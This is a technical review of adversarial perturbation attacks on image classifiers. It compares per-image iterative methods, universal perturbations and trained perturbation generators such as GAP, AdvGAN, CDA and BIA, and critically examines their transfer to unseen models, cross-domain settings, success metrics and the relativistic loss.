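# Perturbation generators that fool unseen image classifiers across models and data domains

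## Adversarial images, surrogate models and how success is counted

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, gives it the wrong label. The alteration, or perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for each picture or train a second network, a perturbation generator, that turns any picture into an adversarial one in a single pass. Either way, the attacker needs a classifier to develop the perturbations on, but it can be different from the one they want to fool. This can work because classifiers with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same altered image, a pattern that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) set out to explain.

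### What the attacker computes

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, which gives a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. To train the network, engineers minimise a loss, nearly always the cross-entropy. For an image x with true class y it is

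J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

so a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to push this number down. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to push it up. For that the attacker needs the loss gradient with respect to the image, ∇J, which holds one entry for every colour value of every pixel: the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. One backward pass through the network yields all the entries at once.

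The attacker must also keep the change small. Most of this literature uses the l-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single entry. A perturbation budget of ε = 16 means that no colour value may change by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 because viewers see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Budgets of 10 and 16 are now the most common.

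Changes this small can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a single linear unit that multiplies its n inputs by weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output rises by εmn. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the size of the image, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size is not aligned with the weights, so its effects on the output mostly cancel.

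A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has less. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, separates black-box attackers into those who can read the classifier's scores, those who can read only its final label, and those who never interact with it. The last group must rely on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate model, a classifier they hold and can inspect, and then trying the finished image on the unseen victim model.

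An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class and succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a class the attacker chose beforehand and must produce that label. The difference is large on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most of these experiments. Kurakin and colleagues complained that untargeted attacks often only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, so they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

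### Attacks that start afresh for every image

The simplest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient at the clean image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by the whole budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

This single step would be the best possible move if the loss were linear across the whole budget. Because it isn't, Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Their method, which later work calls I-FGSM, repeatedly moves every pixel value by a small amount α, then clips it to stay within ε of the original and within the 0–255 range. With α = 1 and a budget of ε = 16, they took 20 steps.

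Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure, except that it usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard. "Projection" means returning to the nearest point inside the budget, which for an l-infinity bound is clipping. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better. However, the evidence concerns the network that supplies the gradients, and an attack that is nearly perfect on that network can still transfer poorly to others.

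The 2026 benchmark shows how bad the problem is. Wang and colleagues computed each attack on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and, for the iterative methods, ten steps. The figures are the percentages of adversarial images that each classifier mislabelled. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (victim) | ViT (victim) |
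|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, repeated steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| DIM, with momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |

Increasing the attack from one step to ten doubles its success rate on the surrogate but cuts it by a third on VGG-16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already noticed this pattern in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model.

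The usual explanation is overfitting to the surrogate. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared making an adversarial image to training a model, with the pixels as the weights, the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test data. Using one surrogate is then like training on a single example. Two classifiers have similar class boundaries around a given image, but the boundaries differ in detail, and there may be small regions where only one classifier is wrong. Twenty small steps that each follow the surrogate's gradient can easily end in such a region, while a single large step is unlikely to. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, success against three other networks gradually fell.

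Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of the sum:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁
x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1))

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries stops any one step from dominating. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, roughly the best value in their tests, every past gradient counts equally. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while erratic ones cancel. Against Inception-v4, with the closely related Inception-v3 as surrogate, momentum raised the success rate from I-FGSM's 22.8% to 48.8%. Momentum may help by moving the perturbation out of regions that fool only the surrogate. Dong and colleagues also suggested that steadier steps leave more pixels far from their starting values, which makes the perturbation larger overall even though its largest entry is no bigger.

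*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the diverse inputs method (DIM), which borrows from data augmentation, the practice of training networks on randomly altered copies of their images. At each step, with probability 0.5, DIM resizes the current image to a random size, pads it with zeros at a random position, and takes the gradient through that altered copy. Otherwise it uses the image unchanged. This gives little advantage to perturbations that work only at one exact alignment with the surrogate's filters. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, Inception-v4 as victim and a budget of 15, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images. Adding random resizing raised this to 35.5%, momentum alone to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%.

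Whether random resizing helps an attack depends on the surrogate. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, switched it on and off while holding the rest of the attack fixed. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, resizing raised average success against four ImageNet victims from 44.0% to 58.6%. With a surrogate trained on l-infinity-bounded adversarial images to resist them, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen propose, as a candidate mechanism, that resizing averages out noise in the gradient, and that the second kind of surrogate has little noise to remove, so resizing only adds distortion. Whatever the mechanism, the strength of a per-image iterative attack depends on its settings and its surrogate, so a generator that beats "DIM" has beaten only one configuration of it. Much stronger per-image attacks have also appeared since DIM.

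### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern v that an attacker adds to every image, instead of computing a new perturbation for each. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a v that stays within the budget and changes the predicted label of most images. Their algorithm starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of images. If an image plus v still receives its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would push that image across a class boundary, adds the change to v, and brings v back within the budget. It stops once v changes the labels of enough images in the set.

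With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen ImageNet images, depending on the network. They also showed cross-model transfer, meaning success against a classifier trained for the same task but with a different architecture or weights. The pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks. The networks assigned many of the altered images to a few dominant classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed occupy large regions of image space.

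*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) computes the pattern without images. It feeds the pattern alone into the surrogate and adjusts it until the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible, on the theory that this spurious activity will later drown out whatever a real photograph contributes. The pattern was much weaker than the version computed from images, changing 47.1% of labels on VGG-16 against 78.3%. Across pairs of different networks the average was 41.3%, which is substantial for an attack built without images. A trained generator takes only slightly more computation to use than a fixed pattern and can, at least in principle, adapt to each image.

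### Five ways to count

These papers use several measures of attack success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images that still receive their true label after the attack. The increase in error rate is the error rate after the attack minus the error rate before it. Wang and colleagues define the success rate of untargeted attacks as the share of adversarial images that do not receive their true label. For targeted attacks, the success rate is the share that receive the label the attacker chose.

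In a hypothetical example, the victim classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly before an untargeted attack and 300 after it. The attack changes 640 predictions and, for simplicity, never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Then 460 images go from right to wrong, 180 change from one wrong label to another, 60 keep their wrong label, and 300 stay right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
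| Top-1 accuracy after the attack | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Attack success rate, all images | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Fooling rate | 640 of 1,000 | 64% |
| Attack success rate, images first classified correctly | 460 of 760 | 60.5% |
| Increase in error rate | 70% minus 24% | 46 points |

So the same attack scores 70%, 64%, 60.5% or 46%, depending on the measure. The highest figure overstates the attack's effect, because 24% of the images were already misclassified and an attack that did nothing would score 24%. The fooling rate for such an attack would be zero, as it should be, but the fooling rate also counts 180 images on which the victim model changed from one wrong answer to another. The targeted success rate can't be derived from any of these numbers. All 700 wrong answers could be classes other than the chosen one, and with 1,000 classes, most of them probably would be.

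Fooling rate and success rate against true labels can differ noticeably when attacks are weak. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the generator method CDA, included plain Gaussian noise as a control. At a budget of 10, noise alone had a fooling rate of 18.1% on a ResNet-50 and left top-1 accuracy at 70.7%, which is a success rate of 29.3% against true labels. One of the paper's weaker generators had a fooling rate of 22.0% and a success rate of 32.3%. Comparing the generator's 32.3% with the noise's 18.1% would make the attack look strong, though it beats noise by only three or four points when both are scored the same way. The difference between the measures disappears when nearly every attack succeeds. A generator tested on VGG-16, its own surrogate, reached a fooling rate of 99.6% and left accuracy at 0.4%.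 The paper reports fooling rate, increase in error or success rate depending on the comparison, so its figures are not all directly comparable.

Researchers can avoid most of this by testing only on images that the networks already classify correctly. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and Xie and colleagues did the same with 5,000. On such a set every changed label is a new error, so the fooling rate, the untargeted success rate and the increase in error are equal. However, such images are probably easier to classify than average.

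Even with a single measure of success, the result depends on which images are counted. In the experiment by Jiang and Chen, random resizing lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's success rate against ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, by 16.2 points over all images and by 19.0 points over the images that ConvNeXt had classified correctly. A gap of two or three points between attacks from different papers can come from this choice alone.

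## Perturbation generators and how far their output depends on the image

An attacker trains a perturbation generator once against a surrogate, on ten thousand to more than a million images, and then no longer needs the surrogate or its gradients. A per-image iterative attack adjusts the pixels of one image, while training a generator adjusts the weights of a network that must then work on images it wasn't trained on.

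### The training loop

The generator methods differ mainly in their loss, and the loop around it hardly changes. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* gives it for CDA in roughly these steps:

1. Draw a batch of images from the training set.
2. Pass them through the generator, which returns an unrestricted output for each.
3. Project each output into the perturbation budget around its own input image.
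4. Pass the projected images through the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen.
5. Compute the loss.
6. Send the gradient back through the surrogate and the projection, and update only the generator's weights.

The attacker repeats this until the loss settles. The images need no labels, because the surrogate's prediction for the clean image can stand in for the true class. The simplest loss is the cross-entropy for that class, which the generator learns to raise. CDA replaces it with a relativistic loss, computed on the difference between the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed and the clean image. Training can be long compared with a single attack. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced BIA, uses one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images in batches of 16, or about 75,000 updates.

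The projection in step 3 is the same clipping that I-FGSM and PGD apply after each step, here applied to the generator's output. For an input image x, a generator G and a budget ε, the adversarial image is

x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)))

The max and min enforce the budget, and the outer clip enforces the 0–255 range. If a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 10, a generator output of 180 is projected to 110, and an output of 95 stays at 95. The generator can therefore return something that looks nothing like the input, and every pixel of the finished image will still be within 10 of the original. Clipping also affects training, because changing 180 to 181 wouldn't change the finished image. A clipped pixel therefore contributes no gradient, and the generator learns from the pixels still inside the budget.

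CDA, BIA and the targeted method TTP all use the same kind of generator, taken from work on style transfer, where a network repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. Downsampling layers first shrink the image into a smaller grid with many channels, each recording how strongly some learned feature is present at each place. Residual blocks then process this grid, each computing a correction and adding it to its input. Finally, upsampling layers expand the result to the original size.

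Some versions smooth the generator's output before projecting it:

x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(W ∗ G(x), x − ε)))

Here W is a small Gaussian kernel, usually 3 by 3, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Smoothing before projection keeps every change within ε. Blurring the finished image would also blur the photograph, which could move values near a sharp edge by more than ε. CDA makes smoothing optional and uses it mainly for attacking adversarially trained models. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced TTP, builds smoothing into the training loop to steer the generator away from fine, high-frequency noise.

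### The first generators

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators to make a classifier output a chosen class t while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. For a generator g and a classifier f, they minimised

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

where L₂ measures the distance between two lists of numbers by their squared differences. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one. In the second, r takes the classifier's original probabilities, sets the chosen class to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescales everything to sum to one. If a classifier gives a handwritten digit probabilities of 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants a "7", the goal becomes roughly 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The true class drops to second place and the rest keep their order.

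This loss penalizes changes to pixels, with weight β, but does not cap them. Lowering β weakens the penalty and raises the success rate. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reducing β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one generator design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits visibly worse. On ImageNet, the best design reached success rates between 83.0% and 92.1% for four chosen classes after only 6,400 training steps.

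Baluja and Fischer's attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. One set of MNIST generators succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier they were trained on, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against one that differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once roughly doubled success against the two left out, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. So learning a generator doesn't produce transfer by itself, at least for targeted attacks on small digit classifiers.

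*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) added the fixed budget. Its method, GAP, outputs a perturbation instead of a finished image. If the perturbation is too large, GAP scales the whole perturbation down to the budget before adding it to the image. With a budget of 10 and a largest entry of 40, scaling divides every entry by four, so a change of 8 elsewhere in the image shrinks to 2, whereas clipping would leave it at 8. For untargeted attacks, the loss is either −log H for the true class or log H for the class with the lowest predicted probability, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the chosen class.

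GAP comes in two forms. In the universal form, the generator receives one fixed pattern of random noise instead of a photograph. It therefore produces a single perturbation for all images, and the network serves only to find it. In the image-dependent form, the generator receives the photograph. At a budget of 10, the universal form changed 83.7% of VGG-16's predictions, against 78.8% for the older algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in the GAP paper's comparison. The image-dependent form took 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card.

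Poursaeed and colleagues tested how well universal perturbations transfer between models, bounding the perturbation's l2 norm instead of its l-infinity norm. A pattern trained on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 89.6% of images but the less similar ResNet-152 on only 52.2%. Training on both VGG models raised the ResNet-152 rate to just 54.1%, which suggests that adding a second surrogate from the same family helps little.

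In early 2018 Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, presented AdvGAN, which took its design from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator of artificial images alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. AdvGAN has a generator G that outputs a perturbation, a discriminator D that compares perturbed with clean images, and the classifier under attack. The loss has three terms:

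L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is low when the classifier outputs the chosen class. L_GAN is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). The discriminator learns to raise it and the generator learns to lower it. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so it penalises only perturbations whose l2 norm exceeds a limit c.

On MNIST, with the pixel bound held fixed, AdvGAN's full loss gave an attack success rate of 98.3%, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's. The discriminator's contribution is odd because it is meant to make images realistic, and Poursaeed and colleagues found the opposite effect when they added a discriminator's loss to their universal generator. It is also hard to credit the discriminator with the images' realism. In a test with 500 judgements, people picked AdvGAN's ImageNet-style images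 over the originals as the more realistic 49.4% of the time, close to chance. But the budget was 0.01, about 2.5 out of 255 if colour values run from 0 to 1, and changes that small would probably go unnoticed even without a discriminator.

AdvGAN attacks an unseen classifier by querying it, training a local copy on its outputs, and attacking the copy. When Xiao and colleagues trained the copy once, on clean images, success rates against five classifiers ranged from 10.3% to 87.3%, with the highest against a classifier that had the same architecture as the copy. Success rates rose to 78.5%–94.0% when they kept retraining the copy on the target classifier's outputs for the generator's latest images, which is possible only for an attacker who can query the target.

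### A discriminator that never learns

The CDA and TTP papers keep the GAN term "discriminator" but use it for the frozen surrogate. A GAN's discriminator outputs one score, real or generated, and trains alongside the generator, so when the generator finds a way to fool it, its weights change until that method stops working. The frozen surrogate outputs a score for every class, and its weights don't change.

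Freezing the surrogate makes training simpler, since the attacker minimises one loss instead of balancing two networks against each other. But it also means the surrogate never learns to resist the perturbations that fool it. If one texture fools the surrogate on most photographs, the generator can lower its loss by adding that texture to every photograph, and nothing in the training penalises the repetition. The surrogate doesn't reward realism either, so only the perturbation budget keeps the image close to the original.

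### Is a generator more than a universal perturbation?

A generator that adds the same texture to every photograph is equivalent to a universal perturbation but takes more computation. The literature describes some generators as universal and others as adapting to the image, but these labels aren't evidence of how much the output varies. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* calls CDA "instance-agnostic" and a "universal adversarial function", while Naseer and colleagues call TTP "instance-adaptive", although the two methods share an architecture and a lead author. Part of the disagreement is only about terminology. In the CDA paper, "instance-agnostic" covers any attack that learns from a collection of images instead of optimising for one, and such an attack can still produce different perturbations for different images. The TTP paper even criticises earlier generators,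 including CDA, for depending on features of the individual input.

Nakka and Alahi (2025) make the most direct claim that perturbations are nearly constant across images. Their paper, *NAT*, proposes training separate generators against single channels of the surrogate. They observed that BIA and LTP, two methods that train the generator to disturb a hidden layer, produced nearly identical patterns whatever the input image. With VGG-16 as surrogate, both methods covered different photographs with the same circular texture. For LTP, they measured how much each of the 512 channels in the attacked layer changed between clean and adversarial images. One channel changed a great deal, a handful changed moderately, and 424 (83%) were largely unaffected. Images they synthesised to strongly activate the eight most disturbed channels also showed circular textures.

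That explains why the texture works on VGG-16, but the measurement shows which channels change, not how the perturbation differs between photographs. A generator that placed its circles differently on every image, say along the outlines of the main object, could produce the same histogram. The claim that the patterns are nearly identical is based on visual inspection.

Baluja and Fischer had already seen a generator ignore its input, and their experiment suggests that the form of its output is one cause. A network trained to output a complete image adapted its changes to each picture, while the same architecture trained to output only a perturbation to add to the picture produced almost the same one every time, usually near an edge or corner. A larger network of the second kind, with soccer ball as the chosen class, put a faint piece of a soccer ball in the same place on every photograph.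 Baluja and Fischer reasoned that a change near the border disturbs the classifier's other outputs less, which their loss rewards. The complete-image form also succeeded more often, on at least 83.0% of images for every chosen class, against at most 66.0% for the other form. However, it altered the images more, so the extra success may come from larger changes.

*Regional Homogeneity* (2019) studies a related network, which transforms gradients into perturbations, and explains near-constant output more generally as under-fitting. A model that fits its training data loosely has low variance, and in the extreme case it returns almost the same output for any input. Because the goal was a universal perturbation, the training deliberately encouraged under-fitting, and a fixed vector then replaced the input. An ordinary perturbation generator may also come to produce near-constant output, without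 any such encouragement, if a single pattern fools the surrogate on most images.

In GAP, Poursaeed and colleagues trained image-dependent and universal generators against the same classifiers and found evidence that access to the image can help. All figures are for a budget of 10 and the classifier used in training. The untargeted rows give fooling rates, and the targeted rows give the share of images classified as the chosen label.

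| Attack | One pattern for all images (%) | Generator that sees the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 83.7 | 80.8 |
| Untargeted, VGG-19 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| Untargeted, Inception-v3 | 82.7 | 98.3 |
| Targeted, Inception-v3, class "knot" | 63.6 | 95.0 |
| Targeted, Inception-v3, class "teapot" | 62.2 | 90.6 |
| Targeted, Inception-v3, mean of ten random classes | 52.0 | 89.1 |

On the two VGG networks, giving the generator the image made little difference, and on VGG-16 it did slightly worse with the image. A generator that takes the image as input could always learn to ignore it, so that result must come from imperfect training or differences in set-up. For targeted attacks the input mattered a lot, which makes sense because any strong texture can often push a photograph out of its class, whereas pushing every photograph into one particular class within a budget of 10 probably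 requires using what the photograph already contains. Poursaeed and colleagues also noted that the perturbations contain features of the input images, even in the untargeted case, where they describe the patterns as simple.

None of these figures is for an unseen victim. The CDA paper compares its generators with the fixed patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on other networks, again at a budget of 10, and the results are mixed. With ResNet-152 as surrogate and VGG-16 as victim, a CDA generator trained on ImageNet reached a fooling rate of 95.4%, compared with 47.0% for the fixed pattern. With the roles reversed, the generator reached 52.6% and the fixed pattern 63.4%. The generator's higher rate in the first case doesn't show that it adapts to the image, since it may have learned a better fixed pattern.

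In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues passed an image through a BIA generator trained against ResNet-152 and averaged the channels after each block to see what it had computed. The downsampling layers extracted the image's distinctive features with little noise. The residual blocks added noise, in a way that reminded them of an iterative attack, and mostly suppressed or reversed those features. The upsampling layers then rebuilt a full-size image. They concluded that the downsampling layers are essential to transfer because those layers determine which features the later ones attack.

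They also compared this generator with two improved variants of BIA, using a photograph of a Boeing 747. For each position in the downsampling output, a map showed whether the variant's average activation was higher than the original's. The variants' activations were higher mostly on the aircraft, and the original's mostly on the background. This shows that the generator's early layers respond to the content of the picture, as the early layers of almost any image network would, but not that its final output does. The map also compares two generators on one image, whereas testing input dependence requires comparing one generator on two images, and it marks tiny and large differences in activation the same way.

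### A test that would settle it

A simple way to test whether a generator's success depends on the image is to add the perturbation it makes for image A to image B and see whether the classifier still gets B wrong. If, over many pairs, swapped perturbations fool the classifier about as often as an image's own, the generator is in effect producing a universal perturbation, however complex its inner layers are. If they work little better than random noise of the same size, its success depends on the image. Results in between show how much adapting to the image helps. The test requires no new training, and it would detect image dependence even when the perturbations look alike to a person but their placement affects whether they work.

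For generators that output a complete image, such as CDA and BIA, the projection complicates this. Suppose a generator ignores its input and always returns the value 128 at some pixel. With a budget of 10, an image with 100 at that pixel ends up with 110, and an image with 200 ends up with 190. The perturbations are +10 and −10, although the generator's output is the same. Swapping the finished perturbations would therefore make this generator look adaptive. A second swap, which projects the generator's unrestricted output for A around B, fixes the problem. A generator that always returns the same picture loses no success under this second swap, and one that adds a fixed pattern to its input loses none under the first. The attack depends on how the network responds to the particular image only if both swaps greatly lower the success rate.

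The test should cover unseen classifiers as well as the surrogate, because the results may differ. Seeing the image helped GAP fool the classifier it had trained against, for instance. If the image-specific part of a perturbation helps against the surrogate but not against other networks, it overfits the surrogate, as a per-image iterative attack does.

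## Cross-domain transfer and the relativistic loss

Besides the victim's weights, an attacker may lack images like those the victim was trained on, or a classifier trained for the victim's task. Papers on perturbation generators call all of these situations "cross-domain", although some are much harder for the attacker than others. CDA's results come from two of them, and its fooling rates depend heavily on which one applies.

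### Three set-ups with the same name

| Set-up | Generator's training images | Surrogate | Victims | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images only | Paintings or comics | ImageNet classifier | Other ImageNet classifiers | CDA |
| Unrelated images and surrogate (strict) | Paintings, comics or chest X-rays | Chest X-ray classifier | ImageNet classifiers | CDA |
| ImageNet against other tasks | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet classifier | Classifiers of birds, cars, aircraft and so on | BIA |

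When only the training images are unrelated, the surrogate still gives the attacker good information about the victim's domain. It was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and its gradients reflect that training even when the input is a painting. The paintings don't need ImageNet labels because the training loop doesn't use labels.

In the strict cross-domain setting, neither the training images nor the surrogate comes from the victim's domain. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* studies this setting with CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The paper trains generators against CheXNet on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images or 10,000 X-rays, then tests them on ImageNet classifiers.

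BIA works in the opposite direction, from ImageNet to other domains. This also technically meets the strict definition, since the attacker has neither the victim's images nor a classifier for its task. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, ImageNet covers most common categories, so a classifier trained on it has learned from many images of birds and cars, which are absent from CheXNet's training data.

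Other papers use different names for these set-ups. Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which introduced LTP, uses "strict" when only the images are unrelated and "extreme" when the surrogate is also unrelated. The CDA paper calls the easier case "black-box" in its experiments, but presents it in the abstract as evidence of transfer between domains. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists CDA as "CDTP". In all three set-ups, the attacker has the image they want to alter and lacks only a collection of similar images to train on.

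### How the relativistic loss works

Ordinary cross-entropy looks at the perturbed image alone. CDA's relativistic loss also uses the surrogate's output for the clean image, an idea it takes from a 2018 loss for GANs. Let a be the surrogate's logits for the clean image, a′ its logits for the perturbed image, and y the true class. The two losses are

CE = −log( exp(a′_y) / Σₖ exp(a′_k) )

RCE = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′_k − a_k) )

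The generator learns to raise whichever loss the attacker chooses. Their gradients with respect to the perturbed image's logits have the same form:

∂CE/∂a′_i = p′_i − [i = y]

∂RCE/∂a′_i = r_i − [i = y]

Here p′ is the softmax of a′, r is the softmax of the differences a′ − a, and [i = y] equals 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. A negative entry means that lowering that logit raises the loss.

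Suppose there are three classes and the clean logits a are (10, 0, 0), so the surrogate is almost certain of the first class. Before the perturbation has any effect, a′ equals a. Under cross-entropy, p′_y is 0.9999 and the gradient for the true class is about −0.0001. Under the relativistic loss, the three differences a′ − a are zero, so r is one third for each class and the gradient is −0.67. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be −0.999, whatever the clean logits were.

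| Situation | Clean logits | Perturbed logits | True-class gradient, CE | True-class gradient, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect yet | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | −0.0001 | −0.67 |
| Halfway | (10, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 0) | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Surrogate fooled | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 10, 0) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Surrogate wrong from the start | (0, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 0) | −1.00 | −0.67 |

The advantage is therefore greatest at the start and disappears once the attack succeeds. The CDA paper says that the relativistic gradient is also stronger when the surrogate misclassifies the clean image, but the last row is a counterexample. Cross-entropy has its largest gradient when the true class has almost no probability. With 1,000 classes, the two gradients would be nearly equal in that case.

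A larger gradient doesn't necessarily make a better attack. The paper supports its argument with a test that ran MI-FGSM against VGG-16 on 100 random images with each loss, and the relativistic loss gave larger gradients. But MI-FGSM normalises each gradient, so making every gradient a thousand times larger would leave the attack unchanged. Adam, the optimiser that updates CDA's generators, also largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size.

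Two other differences are more likely to matter. The first is how the loss weights images. Under cross-entropy, images on which the surrogate is very confident contribute almost nothing to a training batch, and those on which it is already unsure dominate. Under the relativistic loss, all images start with equal weight. The second is how hard the loss pushes up each wrong class. With clean logits of (10, 5, 0), cross-entropy pushes the second class up about 150 times as hard as the third, because it is the surrogate's runner-up. The relativistic loss initially pushes both up equally. This might keep the generator from relying on the surrogate's particular runner-up classes, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

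The paper also defines the loss inconsistently, first subtracting class probabilities and later, in the gradient analysis, logits. If the inputs are probabilities, the gradient passes back through the surrogate's own softmax, which is nearly flat when the surrogate is certain. In the example with logits (10, 0, 0), the gradient on the true-class logit would then be about −0.0001, the same as for ordinary cross-entropy, so the paper's argument depends on using logits.

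The surrogate is frozen and the clean image never passes through the generator, so the clean logits are constants that set a reference point. The method therefore can't force the surrogate to keep high confidence on clean images, although the paper also states that it does. For the same reason, CDA's targeted loss is relativistic only in name. It adds the cross-entropy of the perturbed image for the chosen class to the cross-entropy of the clean image for its true class. The generator can't affect the second term, so that term contributes no gradient.

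Like the relativistic loss, GAP's untargeted loss counters vanishing gradients. It takes the logarithm of the cross-entropy, which changes the gradient in the example from −0.0001 to about −1.

### Does the loss make perturbations independent of the domain?

The CDA paper tested the relativistic loss by training generators on paintings against a ResNet-152, once with each objective. At least for this surrogate and these images, the relativistic loss helped, raising the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and by between 7 and 9 points on VGG-19, SqueezeNet and DenseNet-121.

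The paper goes further and concludes that the relativistic loss gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image it trains on. This claim has some merit, because a painting and a photograph usually produce very different logits, and subtracting the clean logits gives both the same starting point. But the gradient also passes back through the surrogate's layers to the pixels, and how those layers change it depends on the image, so equal gradients at the last layer can still produce different perturbations.

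If the argument is right, the relativistic loss should help most when the training images come from a foreign domain. Nakka and Salzmann's results allow a check, because they trained both GAP, whose loss uses only the perturbed image, and CDA on three image collections against five ImageNet surrogates. The table below averages fooling rates at a perturbation budget of 10 over the 20 pairs in which the surrogate and victim are different networks. The remaining columns give CDA's lead over GAP for each surrogate, in percentage points.

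| Training images | GAP (%) | CDA (%) | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.5 | 76.5 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Comics | 71.3 | 75.8 | −1.3 | +29.2 | +0.2 | −9.2 | +3.6 |
| Paintings | 66.5 | 71.3 | +14.7 | +10.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

(The published averages for comics and paintings are higher for both methods, because they include attacks on the surrogate itself.)

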